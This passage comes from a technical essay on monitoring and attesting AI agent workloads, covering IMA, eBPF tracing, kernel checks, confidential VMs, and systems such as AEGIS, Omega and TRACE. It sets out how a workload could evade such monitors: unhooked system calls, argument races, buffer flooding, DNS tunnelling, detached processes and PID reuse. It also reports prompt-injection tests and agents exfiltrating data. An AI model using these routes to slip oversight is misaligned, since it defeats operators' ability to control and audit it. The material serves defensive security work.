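The rule also affects protection against replay. In the draft, each machine numbers its status messages in increasing order, and the validator rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last. A restart resets the count, so the validator has to accept low numbers again, and an attacker might resend an old "pass" message whose number is now high enough to be accepted. The signature covers the machine's identifier, the status, the message number and a timestamp, but no session identifier, so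 the validator has to reject old messages by their timestamps unless the signing key has changed too. Adding the boot identifier and the process's start time to the signed data would tie each message to one instance.

Credentials can outlast the process that received them. If the coding agent obtained a SPIRE certificate at 10:00 with the default lifetime of one hour, a copy in the container's files would still work after the crash at 10:05. Spina and colleagues suggest issuing and renewing SPIFFE credentials only while a machine passes attestation. They add that SPIRE's own checks do not meet their requirements, because they cover platform metadata and scheduling but not the integrity of the running software. A proxy that keeps the credential outside the sandbox can act faster, since it can compare the caller's container and its current start time with the approved ones on every push. The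 supervisor can also detect an exit immediately by waiting on a pidfd for the container's first process.

A restarted agent may reload its saved conversation and state that the supervisor has already approved its task. That statement is a self-report. If hostile instructions caused the problem before the crash, the saved conversation may still contain them. Starting a new container from the approved image removes changes in the writable layer, but not files on a mounted volume.

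A restart should reset only trust. If it also cleared suspicious findings, a workload could erase them by crashing. The supervisor can attach these findings to the image, the volume or the job, so that they still count when the next instance requests a credential.

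## Measuring a workload while it runs

The supervisor checks the coding agent's image digest and start time at 10:00. If the agent downloads a program at 11:20 and runs it, both values still match when the agent requests its push credential at 13:00. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, because the workload that receives the credential is no longer in the state the supervisor checked.

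*Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes changes that software other than the agent can make after a virtual machine has booted and passed its check. A set-up tool such as Ansible can reconfigure the machine, a Kubernetes webhook can add an unrequested container to a pod, and a misconfigured controller can loosen the network rules that applied at launch.

A supervisor can take readings at intervals or have the kernel record events as they happen. Periodic readings miss anything that appears and disappears between them. An event record captures it, but only if the kernel has a recording point on the path the workload used.

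### Hashing files as the kernel loads them

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) applies the idea of the image digest to files that the kernel loads later. Its measuring functions have been in the kernel since version 2.6.30, according to the project's wiki on SourceForge. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes three steps when a process runs a program or opens a file:

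1. The kernel compares the file's attributes with a policy.
2. If a measurement rule matches, it computes a hash of the file's contents.
3. If it has not logged this hash before, it adds an entry to a log and, on a machine with a TPM, extends one of the chip's registers, usually the one numbered 10.

Extending a register combines its old value with the new entry. If Rₖ is the register's value after entry k, and mₖ is the hash of that entry, then

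Rₖ = H(Rₖ₋₁ ∥ mₖ),

where ∥ joins two values end to end. A remote verifier receives the log and a signed copy of the register, recomputes the chain from the log, and compares the results. An intruder who deleted the entry for the program of 11:20 would make them differ. A supervisor that already trusts the host's kernel can read the log directly.

The log shows that the kernel loaded certain contents at least once, but not how often. If the agent runs the downloaded program again at 12:00, the kernel adds no entry by default, because the hash is already recorded. For the same reason, if one container has already loaded a Python interpreter, the kernel adds no entry when another container loads an identical copy. Standard entries also don't identify the process. IMA can write a separate audit record that includes the PID, the user and the command. The supervisor needs this record to link a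 file to one container.

The policy determines which files the kernel measures. The Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture/Recipes* shows built-in rules that skip the kernel's own `/proc` and `/sys` file systems, and recommends custom rules for general-purpose machines. If an operator also excludes a file system that the agent can write to, the agent can run programs from there without leaving an entry in the measurement log.

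IMA hashes a file when a process first accesses it, so it does not detect later changes in memory. If one process opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading, the kernel logs a violation because the hash may not match what the reader gets. The supervisor should treat a violation as a missing measurement. Interpreted code is a larger gap for AI workloads. A policy can cover scripts that Python opens as files, but not code that the agent passes to the interpreter on the command line or generates in memory.

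IMA can also block files in appraisal mode, where the kernel immediately refuses access to a file whose signature or hash is wrong. This suits a model server that loads the same files every day. A coding agent, however, compiles and runs new programs whose hashes are not on any reference list. For such an agent, the log is more useful for noticing a changed copy of git or the interpreter.

### Recording system calls

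IMA covers files but not what a program does once it runs. Linux administrators can record that with eBPF, a way to attach small programs to chosen points, or hooks, in the running kernel. Before loading an eBPF program, the kernel checks that it will finish and use memory safely. Whenever a process reaches a hook, the attached program runs and can write a record to a buffer, which a collector on the host reads. One set of hooks covers every container on the host, and a workload without kernel privileges cannot remove them.

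Event records are especially useful for short-lived processes. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a temporary script and ends the process within milliseconds, before a monitor that polls the process list can notice it. It also describes a child process that detaches from the agent's session. Its parent then exits, and the visible link between them disappears.

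Cui and colleagues' system records when processes start, load a new program and exit, and when they read, write or rename ordinary files. It marks the agent's processes, and the mark spreads to any child of a marked process, any file a marked process writes and any process that reads a marked file. If the coding agent writes a script to a shared directory and a scheduled job outside the container reads it an hour later, the marked file connects the two processes even though they have no common parent in the sandbox. In a test of this kind, Cui and colleagues reconstructed a chain of events that the agent software's own trace had missed. They measured 0.2% to 3.5% end-to-end overhead on the workloads they tried.

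When a marked child exits, the monitor also marks its parent, whether or not any data passed between them, so a mark shows only possible influence. On a busy machine, a single shared file could spread the mark to many harmless processes. Cui and colleagues also had to handle PID reuse. One version of their monitor stores marks in a table indexed by PID and has to delete each entry when its process ends. In the other, the kernel stores the mark with its own record of the process and discards both together, so a later process with the same PID cannot inherit a stale mark.

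A workload can escape system-call records in several ways:

- It can use a call without a hook. Linux offers several calls for opening or reading a file, and its io_uring interface lets a process submit many operations through shared memory without making the usual call for each.
- It can change an argument in time. A hook at the start of a call reads the file path from the process's memory, and another thread may replace the path before the kernel reads it. Hooks placed later in the call, where the kernel has made its own copy, avoid this.
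- It can flood the buffer. If events arrive faster than the collector reads them, the kernel drops some. The supervisor should count dropped events and treat them as missing evidence.

A hook's position in a call also affects what its record means. A hook at the start of a call records an attempt, which may fail. Cui and colleagues therefore record file operations when the call returns, so a refused write does not mark a file.

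Even a complete record of system calls provides little context for them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates kernel monitoring as the hardest of its architectures to bypass, but notes that the kernel receives calls such as `connect()` and `write()`, not actions such as "send email". Kernel rules can therefore forbid an address or a path, but cannot establish whether an allowed action fits what the user wanted. The specification does not allow vendors to claim compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

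### New programs and network connections

Most system calls are routine, so MITRE's draft framework checks a few kinds against a list or profile. Spina and colleagues propose that a monitor match every new program against a list of expected programs, and every outgoing connection against a list of permitted destinations. The monitor can also compare how often a process uses each system call with a baseline from earlier runs. During a learning period, deviations only raise alerts, so that operators can correct the profile before deviations lead to anything more.

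The list of programs works better for some workloads than for others. If a model server starts a shell, someone has probably broken into it. A coding agent routinely starts shells, compilers and package managers, and an attacker who controls it can do a lot with those same programs. The agent's network destinations are easier to restrict. In the running example, it should connect only to the git proxy and its model server, so a connection anywhere else is worth investigating, whichever program made it.

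A connection record shows where data was sent but not what it contained. For example, the research agent described earlier tunnelled through DNS, and its traffic could look like ordinary name lookups, with the data hidden in the names. Spina and colleagues list recording DNS names as an optional extra and acknowledge that their standard evidence would miss such a tunnel. That evidence would also miss data hidden in permitted API traffic or in the timing of messages.

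### Checking the kernel itself

All these records depend on an honest kernel, so Spina and colleagues also propose periodic checks on the kernel's own data:

| Check | What the monitor compares | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System-call table | Hash of the table with its hash at boot | A call redirected to an attacker's code |
| Interrupt table | Hash of the table with its expected hash | A redirected interrupt handler |
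| Loaded modules | List of kernel modules with a list of permitted ones | An extra module |
| Memory structure | Kernel objects and pointers with the rules they should obey | A process removed from the kernel's own lists |

Hashing a table takes little computation, whereas checking the structure of memory requires a specialised service and may involve gigabytes of data. None of the table checks detects an attacker who uses the kernel's official tracing facilities, such as kprobes, to attach code to a function. The table still points to the right function, but that function now runs the attacker's code too. Finding such code requires listing all active hooks and comparing them with an expected list, which should include the supervisor's own eBPF programs. The draft lets an implementation skip this step if it discloses the omission.

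If an attacker changes the table before the monitor takes its baseline hash at boot, every later hash will match that baseline. The reference value should therefore come from a known kernel build where possible.

If the monitor runs on the kernel it examines, an attacker who controls that kernel can show it the original table. For a virtual machine, the monitor can run below the guest kernel, either in the host or, in some confidential virtual machines, at a higher privilege level inside the machine. In the running example, the container host has no trusted layer below its kernel, so these checks catch careless attackers but cannot replace the assumption that the host is honest.

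### How long a violation can go unnoticed

Suppose a monitor evaluates evidence every T seconds, and a violation that leaves a lasting trace happens at a random moment. The wait until the next evaluation is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, with an average of T/2. If A is the time needed to appraise the evidence and C the time needed to contain the workload, the total delay averages

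T/2 + A + C,

and is at most T + A + C.

With MITRE's default interval of 60 seconds, the wait for the next measurement averages 30 seconds and can reach 60. If appraisal takes 1 second and containment takes 4, the total is 35 seconds on average and 65 at worst. In that time, a container sending out 10 MB per second would send 350 MB on average and 650 MB at worst. A push takes only a few seconds, so the coding agent could finish many of them before it is contained.

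For checks of a state, such as the hash of the system-call table, T/2 applies only if the change persists. If an attacker alters the table and restores it d seconds later, where d is less than T, a check at a random moment catches the change with probability d/T. With a 60-second interval, a 6-second change has a 10% chance of being caught. An attacker who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero, so unpredictable check times help. Event logs do not have this problem, because the entry remains after the event.

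An attacker might also stop the evidence from arriving. The draft addresses this with a dead man's switch, which marks a machine as failed and no longer trusted if it reports nothing for a set time. The recommended window is twice the reporting interval, or 120 seconds by default, which allows for one lost report. However, this window also lets an attacker delay detection by blocking reports. If an attacker takes over x seconds after the last good report and blocks all later ones, the switch acts after 120 − x seconds, which is 90 seconds on average and 120 at worst. If the next report had arrived and revealed the intrusion, the average wait would have been 30 seconds.

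Shortening the interval reduces both figures but uses more processor time. The supervisor can avoid much of the delay by collecting evidence when it needs to make a decision. Spina and colleagues recommend that systems support on-demand checks that use the same evidence and rules as the periodic ones. In the running example, the supervisor would request a new evaluation whenever the agent asks to push, and would withhold the credential until the result arrived. Periodic checks would still be necessary for harm the agent can do without requesting anything.

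### AEGIS

*Attestation is All You Need* reports measurements of such a system, a design for supercomputers called AEGIS. It addresses what the paper calls the hijacked authorised agent, which has a legitimate user's credentials but behaves differently because of hostile text in a data file or a tool's output.

The operator begins with a profile of permitted behaviour, which lists the files, network destinations and tools the agent may use, its limits on time, memory and data volume, and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile by hand or start from a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS then signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules jobs on the cluster, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

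On each machine, a collector attaches eBPF programs to the start of six system calls:

| System call | What AEGIS records |
|---|---|
| `openat` | Files the agent tries to open |
| `read` and `write` | Number of bytes |
| `connect` | Network connections |
| `sendto` | Data sent to the network |
| `execve` | Programs the agent starts |

Every second by default, the collector signs a bundle containing the access log, the byte counts and a hash of the agent's process state. It sends the bundle to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also issues random challenges so that a machine cannot withhold its evidence. Because the verifier receives bundles from the whole cluster, it can detect when one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, which may be a covert channel between two hijacked agents.

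AEGIS slows the job down for a minor violation. For more serious ones, it removes the agent's access to shared files, suspends the job through Slurm, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

AEGIS was tested against four kinds of attack on one 256-core machine: instructions planted in shared data files, instructions planted in a temporary directory shared with another user's job, a compromised tool, and several agents cooperating to move data out. It detected each kind in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time. In a separate test of six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total, AEGIS raised no alerts.

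The delay says little about AEGIS's ability to detect attacks, because the researchers injected each attack midway through an interval. The wait was therefore always close to T/2, as the results for other intervals confirm:

| Interval | T/2 | Measured delay | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 50 ms | 50.2 ms | 0.439% |
| 1 s | 500 ms | 500.2 ms | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 5.00 s | 0.0039% |

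With the default setting, an attack at the start of an interval would go unnoticed for a full second. Appraisal accounts for only the last fraction of a millisecond of that delay. The paper gives no time for containment, so the total delay is unknown.

The attacks had sent a median of between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. These numbers are low because the payloads were small. A connection at 1 gigabit per second can carry about 62 MB in half a second. Even a 50-byte leak can be serious, since some access tokens are only 40 characters long.

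The detection rate is harder to interpret because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules. In an ablation, they switched off one part of the verifier at a time. The verifier missed exactly one of the four attacks whenever they removed the volume limits, the checks on sensitive files, the search for covert channels or the list of known injection patterns. A profile that restricted only file paths caught none. Each attack therefore depended on one specialised check, and the verifier might have no check that would catch a fifth kind.

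The paper criticises lists of known patterns because attackers can disguise their instructions, and AEGIS leaves its own list off by default. With the list off, however, AEGIS missed the compromised tool in the ablation. In the trials on the real machine, the same kind of attack also broke rules on sensitive files and outgoing data, so the list may matter less in practice. Those rules would not help against an attack that stays within the profile.

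The harmless workflows are a small sample. If the 42 actions had been independent and randomly selected, zero alerts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.9%, since 0.931⁴² is about 0.05. At that rate, an agent that performs 100 actions per job could trigger about seven false alerts per job. The researchers acknowledge that their result does not rule out false alarms.

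AEGIS did better than the alternatives on the same attack traces. A network filter for sensitive data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks, and analyzing each agent separately detected none. This is reasonable evidence that combining several sources helps, although attacks designed by someone else would be a fairer test.

The processor figure of 0.04% covers only the verifier. The eBPF programs also slow down system calls, by 24.0% for opening files, 28.3% for reading and 4.04% for connecting, in tests that repeated one call continuously. Total overhead is lower because real programs spend most of their time on other things. In the researchers' controlled study with ten agents, it ranged from 0.33% for calculation to 3.87% for jobs with heavy file traffic, close to the range Cui and colleagues measured.

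An agent could also avoid triggering any of the six hooks by opening a file with the newer call `openat2` or sending data with `sendmsg`. AEGIS depends on a trusted kernel, collector and scheduler, and it responds only after the first violation. The paper suggests directly blocking access to selected resources, as the git proxy in the running example already does for pushes.

### Collecting evidence inside a confidential virtual machine

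Galanou and colleagues place the recording software in the guest because the host gets no record of system calls made inside a virtual machine. Their prototype combines IMA with eBPF programs and runs in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host.

Several customers may share such a machine, and IMA's log mixes their activity. Galanou and colleagues therefore let each verifier set a policy for its own workload and receive only that workload's evidence. Each request includes a nonce and can specify which files or logs to measure. A component called the reporter then assembles the records, signs them and ties its signature to a report from the processor, which the next section explains.

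One example, an automated build, resembles the work of a coding agent. An eBPF program inspects the arguments of each new program, looks for git commands, and records the repository address and commit. It uses environment variables to decide which build job a command belongs to, but a process can choose the environment of the programs it starts, so a hostile job might supply another job's identifier. The job could also download code with a tool other than git. IMA's file hashes provide a partial cross-check.

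The two recording methods caused very different delays. Galanou and colleagues ran up to 64 builds at once on a 16-core machine. IMA slowed builds of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, by 3.4% with 8 running at once and by 58% with 64. It slowed builds of the Linux kernel by about 5% with one running and by 62% with 64. Builds open a great many files, and IMA recorded them for the whole system. The eBPF program added negligible delay, but it recorded only git commands. The difference therefore reflects how much each method recorded as well as how it worked.

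A complete report on one workload took about 12 milliseconds, including 5.3 milliseconds for the processor's part. That test covered 12 small files, and more data would take longer. At this speed, a supervisor could request new evidence before every push. The machine also needs 2.63 seconds at boot to verify a 2.6 GB root file system.

Galanou and colleagues measured this overhead but did not run attacks, so their results do not show how many violations the evidence would reveal. They protect the recording software more thoroughly than AEGIS's paper describes. This software is stored on a read-only file system that the guest verifies at boot. One eBPF program prevents other processes from loading or changing eBPF programs, and another guards the log directory.

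Both guards identify the authorised process by its PID and stay active after that process ends. A different process might then inherit its privileges through the PID reuse described in the previous section, unless the system also checks something a new process cannot share. An attacker who took over the guest kernel would be a worse threat, because they could falsify the evidence before the reporter signs it.

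## Hardware-signed evidence when the host is not trusted

Suppose the company moves its coding agent from its own build server to a rented cloud machine. The git proxy that holds the real push token stays on hardware the company controls, but the cloud provider now runs the host. A malicious administrator there, or an intruder with root access, could report a false image digest, start time or event log. The proxy therefore needs evidence that the host cannot forge.

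A confidential virtual machine, which runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, can supply some evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the host. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and signs a report on how the virtual machine started. The trusted computing base no longer includes the host's kernel and hypervisor, but it still includes the processor, its firmware and the manufacturer's signing keys, along with the guest's own firmware and kernel.

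### What the processor measures and signs

The processor hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory as the host loads them, producing the launch measurement. The host can still load altered software, but it cannot give that software the approved measurement.

The initial contents may be only a small program, which then has to measure what it loads. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes a chain of these measurements in Omega, its platform for running AI agents in a confidential virtual machine. The processor measures a small trusted monitor. The monitor loads the guest's firmware, the firmware loads the kernel, and a virtual TPM inside the monitor records a hash of each. The boot continues only if these hashes match reference values stored in the monitor. The launch measurement covers the monitor and its reference values, so it also indirectly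 determines which firmware and kernel can boot.

When the guest requests a report, the processor signs one with a key that neither the host nor the guest can read. The proxy's verifier then checks several fields:

| Field | What the verifier requires |
|---|---|
| Launch measurement | A match with an approved value |
| Firmware version | At least a set minimum, so that the host cannot return to a version with known flaws |
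| Debug status | Off, because debugging can expose the guest's memory |
| User data | The expected value in a short field that the guest fills in |
| Signature | A certificate chain that ends at the manufacturer's root certificate |

A valid signature alone shows only that a genuine processor made the report. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), an article by the cloud provider kvant, notes that a confidential virtual machine with a tampered kernel encrypts its memory just as well and also gets a valid signature.

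The company also has to choose who checks the certificate chain. Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that leads directly to the manufacturer's root certificate from tokens issued by a checking service run by either the cloud provider or the manufacturer. They do not rank these options. But a company that accepts its cloud provider's token is trusting the provider again, so in this example the proxy should check the chain itself.

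Since 2025, researchers with physical access to servers have broken these protections on Intel and AMD processors by attaching devices to the memory bus. Both manufacturers have responded that such attacks are outside their products' threat model. Spina and colleagues also rely on the cloud provider's security controls to handle physical attacks. So a customer who distrusts the provider's administrators must still trust the provider to control physical access to its servers.

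### Binding the report to a connection

A genuine report shows that an approved machine exists somewhere, but not that the proxy is connected to it. An impostor could relay the proxy's nonce to a genuine machine and return that machine's report, as with the forwarded health checks described earlier.

The guest can prevent this by including its encryption key in the report. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, already requires a server to prove that it has the private key matching its public key. If the guest acts as the TLS server, the procedure is:

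1. The guest generates a key pair inside its encrypted memory. Let K be the public key.
2. The proxy sends a fresh nonce N.
3. The guest requests a report with D = H(N ∥ K) in the user-data field.
4. The proxy verifies the report and recomputes D from its own nonce and the public key used on the connection.
5. If the values match, the proxy accepts the connection as coming from the attested machine.

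An impostor can forward the report but cannot complete the connection without the private key, a safeguard that Spina and colleagues call attested transport binding. The safeguard depends on how well the key is protected. If the guest keeps the key in ordinary memory, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel can copy it and impersonate the machine from elsewhere.

The binding also fails if a device between the two ends decrypts the traffic, because the public key on the connection then belongs to that device. Many load balancers and web firewalls do this, and Spina and colleagues expect the problem to affect most real deployments. Operators can use a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it, or set up a second encrypted channel inside the first. kvant configures its cluster to terminate TLS inside the guest.

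TLS lets two parties resume an earlier session without repeating the full handshake, so the attestation behind a resumed session may be hours old. Spina and colleagues suggest turning resumption off, limiting it to the reporting interval, or checking the machine's status again before sending data.

### What the supervisor can no longer observe

Memory encryption keeps out a malicious administrator, but it also keeps out a supervisor on the host, which sees only ciphertext when it inspects the guest's memory. The supervisor can still count bytes on the network, note when the guest exits to the hypervisor, and stop the machine. The company cannot rely even on these observations, because the host might falsify them.

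| Question about the coding agent | Source on an honest host | Source with an untrusted host |
|---|---|---|
| Which image did it start from? | Container runtime on the host | Measured software in the guest |
| Is it the same process as before? | Host kernel | Guest kernel |
| Which programs has it run? | Recorder in the host kernel | Recorder in the guest |
| Where did it push? | Git proxy | Git proxy on the company's own hardware |

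The last row hardly changes, because the proxy doesn't need to look inside the sandbox. The proxy can also withhold the push token from a compromised agent without the host's help. Shutting the agent down does require the host's cooperation, because the host controls the processor time and the network, and a TEE cannot force the host to start or stop anything.

### When evidence from inside is more than a self-report

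The evidence for the middle rows of the table has to come from the same virtual machine as the workload. It is more than a self-report if it meets three conditions:

- The launch measurement, or a chain that starts from it, covers the collector, the program that gathers the evidence.
- The collector runs with privileges that the workload cannot obtain.
- The collector signs with a key that the workload cannot use.

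SEV-SNP can enforce privilege levels inside one virtual machine. The processor keeps a table of which levels may access each page of memory. In Omega's design, the trusted monitor runs at level 0, the software that manages the agents at level 1, and the agents at level 2. An agent cannot read or change the memory of levels 0 and 1. It also has no direct network access, so it must send each message through the software at level 1, which can record it.

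If the collector shares a kernel with the workload, as in the system by Galanou and colleagues, the distinction between what the collector observes and what the workload reports lasts only until the workload takes over that kernel. The launch measurement would still match, because it was taken before the takeover.

The signing key can also be misused without a break-in, because the processor signs whatever the guest puts in the user-data field. If the coding agent could request reports itself, it could obtain a genuine hardware signature over a self-report. AMD's reports include the privilege level for which the guest requested them, so a verifier can reject any report requested for the agent's level.

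Nor does isolating the collector make a value that the workload chose, such as an environment variable, any more reliable.

### Confidential containers

The open-source project Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in its own small virtual machine. The host sends commands such as "start this container" to the Kata agent, a helper program inside the virtual machine that is unrelated to AI agents. The Confidential Containers project runs these virtual machines in trusted execution environments (TEEs).

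A verifier can learn little about such a pod from the launch measurement, because the processor measures the machine before the host sends any commands. The machine's image is also generic, so the measurement is the same whether the host later starts the approved coding agent or a malicious program.

*Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) compares three remedies. First, the operator can restrict Kubernetes to predictable commands, but the Kubernetes interface is very large and still growing. Second, the guest can log every command for a verifier to replay, but some TEEs lack registers that software can extend after launch, and some commands contain values that the verifier cannot predict. Third, the guest can enforce a policy that rejects every command not on a list, an approach that Kata has implemented.

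For the coding agent, it could work as follows:

1. The company writes a policy P that permits one container, with image digest `9a41…` and a fixed start command. It computes the hash H(P).
2. The host starts the virtual machine and supplies H(P) for a field that cannot change after launch. This field is HOSTDATA on AMD processors and MRCONFIGID on Intel's.
3. The host passes P to the guest. Measured software in the guest hashes P and stops if the result differs from the field.
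4. The host commands the Kata agent to start a container, and the Kata agent checks the command against P.
5. The guest downloads the image and checks its digest.
6. The git proxy receives a signed report and checks both the launch measurement and H(P).

The proxy infers the running container's image digest, which it never receives. It can do this because the approved guest software would not have started any other image under policy P.

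The host can supply a different policy, but it cannot hide the change. In kvant's example, an administrator edits the policy to allow commands inside the container. The machine starts, but its report contains a different policy hash, so Trustee, an open-source service that checks evidence and releases secrets, releases none. kvant describes the hash as part of the launch measurement, whereas Kulke lists separate fields for it. If the hash is stored separately, a verifier that compares only the launch measurement would accept the administrator's policy.

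A policy has to cover more than starting containers. An administrator can normally run any command in a container with `kubectl exec`, but kvant's guests reject the underlying request. kvant also recommends restricting requests to read a container's output, mount storage controlled by the host, or replace the policy itself. Without the last restriction, the host could start with the approved policy and loosen it afterwards.

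kvant's story of the thwarted administrator is a thought experiment, published without attack results, and Kulke is more cautious. The policy has no memory, so it cannot require one container to finish before another starts. Its authors have to follow every change to Kata's commands, because a new command may open a hole. Long policies are also hard to write, and Kulke concludes that a policy may not be fully adequate. It also limits what the host can make the guest do, not what an approved container does by itself.

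The service that releases the secrets also needs protection. If Trustee ran unprotected on the untrusted cluster, the same administrator could change its rules. kvant runs it in a TEE on an IBM mainframe and calls the result "something close to unbreakable", which is marketing. This removes Trustee from the cluster administrator's control, but its users now have to trust IBM's hardware as well.

### The split verifier and the lying publisher

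Sending raw runtime evidence to an outside verifier would use a lot of bandwidth and could reveal what the customer is running. Spina and colleagues therefore propose splitting the verifier into a component that gathers the evidence and an appraiser that compares it with the reference values. Both work inside the TEE or right beside it, and only the signed result is sent out.

The git proxy can then no longer check the evidence itself, so it has to trust the appraiser's "pass". A misconfigured appraiser could pass everything, so the draft recommends including a hash of its configuration in the attested evidence. The draft allows the appraiser to run at a higher privilege level than the guest, or as a neighbouring container in the same TEE. A neighbouring container usually shares the workload's kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel could alter the verdict on itself.

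Another component, the publisher, sends the results to the customer. Spina and colleagues consider what happens if an attacker controls it, which they call the lying publisher problem. The publisher might suppress a "fail", resend an old "pass" or alter a result. They propose three defences:

- **Signed artefacts.** The publisher forwards evidence that the TEE has signed, and it does not have the TEE's keys.
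- **Distrust on silence.** The customer's system applies its own timeout, like the dead man's switch described earlier.
- **A public log.** An append-only log holds the appraisal results, so that anyone can compare them with what the publisher sent.

In the draft, the appraiser signs its result, and the publisher also signs each status message with its own key. An attacker who controls the publisher may be able to use the publisher's key to sign a false "pass", so the customer's system should require the appraiser's signed result as well. The public log exposes a suppressed failure only if the publisher cannot keep the result out of the log and somebody compares the log with the publisher's status messages. The timeout is the simplest of the three defences, because the customer can enforce it without the publisher's cooperation.

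SPIRE's selectors do not meet the draft's evidence requirements even on an honest host, and they are weaker still when an untrusted host supplies them. A SPIRE certificate also does not replace transport binding for an outside user, because the certificate alone does not show that the service runs in a genuine TEE.

### Attesting the GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects memory attached to the main processor, but a model server also puts weights and prompts in the memory of a GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode and sign their own reports on their firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks the report, then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU.

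The verifier must check that both reports come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could pair a genuine report from the processor with one from a GPU elsewhere. Spina and colleagues have the two devices derive their nonces from the same inputs, so the verifier can recompute the nonces. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight GPU reports, and the whole machine fails attestation if any of those reports fails. The draft presents this part as guidance rather than a requirement because the manufacturers' methods still differ and are changing.

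### Omega's attested agents

Omega, which Bodea and colleagues presented in December 2025, combines these parts for AI agents. It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and the language model on an H100 GPU. When a user first connects, the platform returns a report whose user-data field covers the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's report, and a hash of the platform's public key. The user checks the report and sets up an encrypted channel.

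Omega stores its measurements of the platform, model and agent because attesting them again for each request would be slow. In the researchers' tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, or 25.5 seconds in total. For each later request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The user receives a report that links the result to a particular model, agent and policy.

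Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with three other arrangements on tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites for agents:

| Arrangement compared | Omega's time per step |
|---|---|
| One confidential virtual machine per agent | 5% to 20% shorter |
| One ordinary virtual machine per agent | 7% longer on average |
| One container per agent | 36% longer on average |

An agent starts in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a new confidential virtual machine. The per-step times don't include the time spent computing measurements.

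More importantly, the prototype does not yet have the privilege levels or the trusted boot, so the researchers measured Omega without them. They separately estimated the delay the levels would add. One round trip between levels takes 24,465 processor cycles, or about 0.01 milliseconds at 2.4 GHz. An agent makes 3 calls to the platform at the start and 2 per step, with 2 switches per call. A task of 31 steps, the longest in the test, would therefore need 65 calls and 130 switches, adding about 1.3 milliseconds. The estimate is plausible, and even a tenfold error would hardly affect speed. But the missing levels would keep an agent away from the software that attests it, so the prototype's results are better evidence of Omega's performance than of its security.

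Bodea and colleagues also verified the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal model. Under the model's assumptions, including that the hardware reports are correct, a user who accepts a report can be sure that a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The wider design also assumes that a component behaves as its measurement implies, and does not defend against a later compromise of that component.

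Omega adds a policy on tool calls, which the platform enforces outside the agent. In tests with hostile instructions planted in the agent's context, attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without the policy and in none with it, although blocking one of the five kinds of attack depended on the user refusing a suspicious request. The researchers wrote the attacks and the matching policies themselves. With the policy active, the strongest model made the correct tool call for 81% of tasks with planted instructions, compared with 99% of tasks without them. A valid report that the policy was in force therefore does not show that the agent completed its task correctly.

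### TRACE and its vendor's claims

Omega's reports use their own format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common one. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, contributed the specification to the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced on 25 August that it would provide neutral governance. The Foundation credits AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as co-developers, but TII (2026) lists Microsoft only as a supporter.

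According to the project's page for the developer preview, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a record is a single signed file with these main parts:

- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights
- the type of TEE and its launch measurement
- a hash of the policy and whether the system enforced it
- the classification of the data, such as "confidential"
- a hash of the transcript of tool calls, and their number
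- the verifier's verdict and a link to a public log

OPAQUE makes the boldest claims for TRACE. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with wide adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". OPAQUE also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that sandbox settings alone do not prove which controls stayed in force. The Linux Foundation's statement describes the record as portable and hardware-enforced, and reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure does not show how many organisations use the software.

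The format alone cannot support Fulkerson's claim. The processor attests to the launch measurement, but the other fields are only as reliable as the software that filled them in. For instance, the project's sample record contains a hash of a Claude model's weights. A company using Claude through Anthropic's service could only copy this hash from Anthropic.

The hash of the tool transcript lets an auditor detect later changes, but it does not show that the transcript is complete. TRACE's reference software enforces policy on calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. If the coding agent runs a script with one shell tool call, the transcript may contain only that command, even though the script may change hundreds of files. To account for those changes, the operator would need a measured recorder inside the guest, separated from the agent's privileges.

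## Turning observations into a trust decision

When the coding agent requests its push credential, the supervisor may have an image digest, the container's settings, an instance identity, a record of events and the agent's own health report. The supervisor needs a rule that combines these into one decision without giving the health report too much weight.

### A ceiling that reports cannot raise

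Let O be everything the supervisor has observed about a workload, and R everything the workload has reported. Suppose the operator defines three levels of access for the coding agent:

- **Level 0:** no credentials and no network.
- **Level 1:** the model server and a read-only copy of the repository.
- **Level 2:** everything in level 1, plus pushes to one branch.

The operator then writes two functions. The first, cap(O), gives the highest level that the observations justify. The second, lim(R), gives the highest level that the report leaves open. The supervisor grants

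G(O, R) = min(cap(O), lim(R)).

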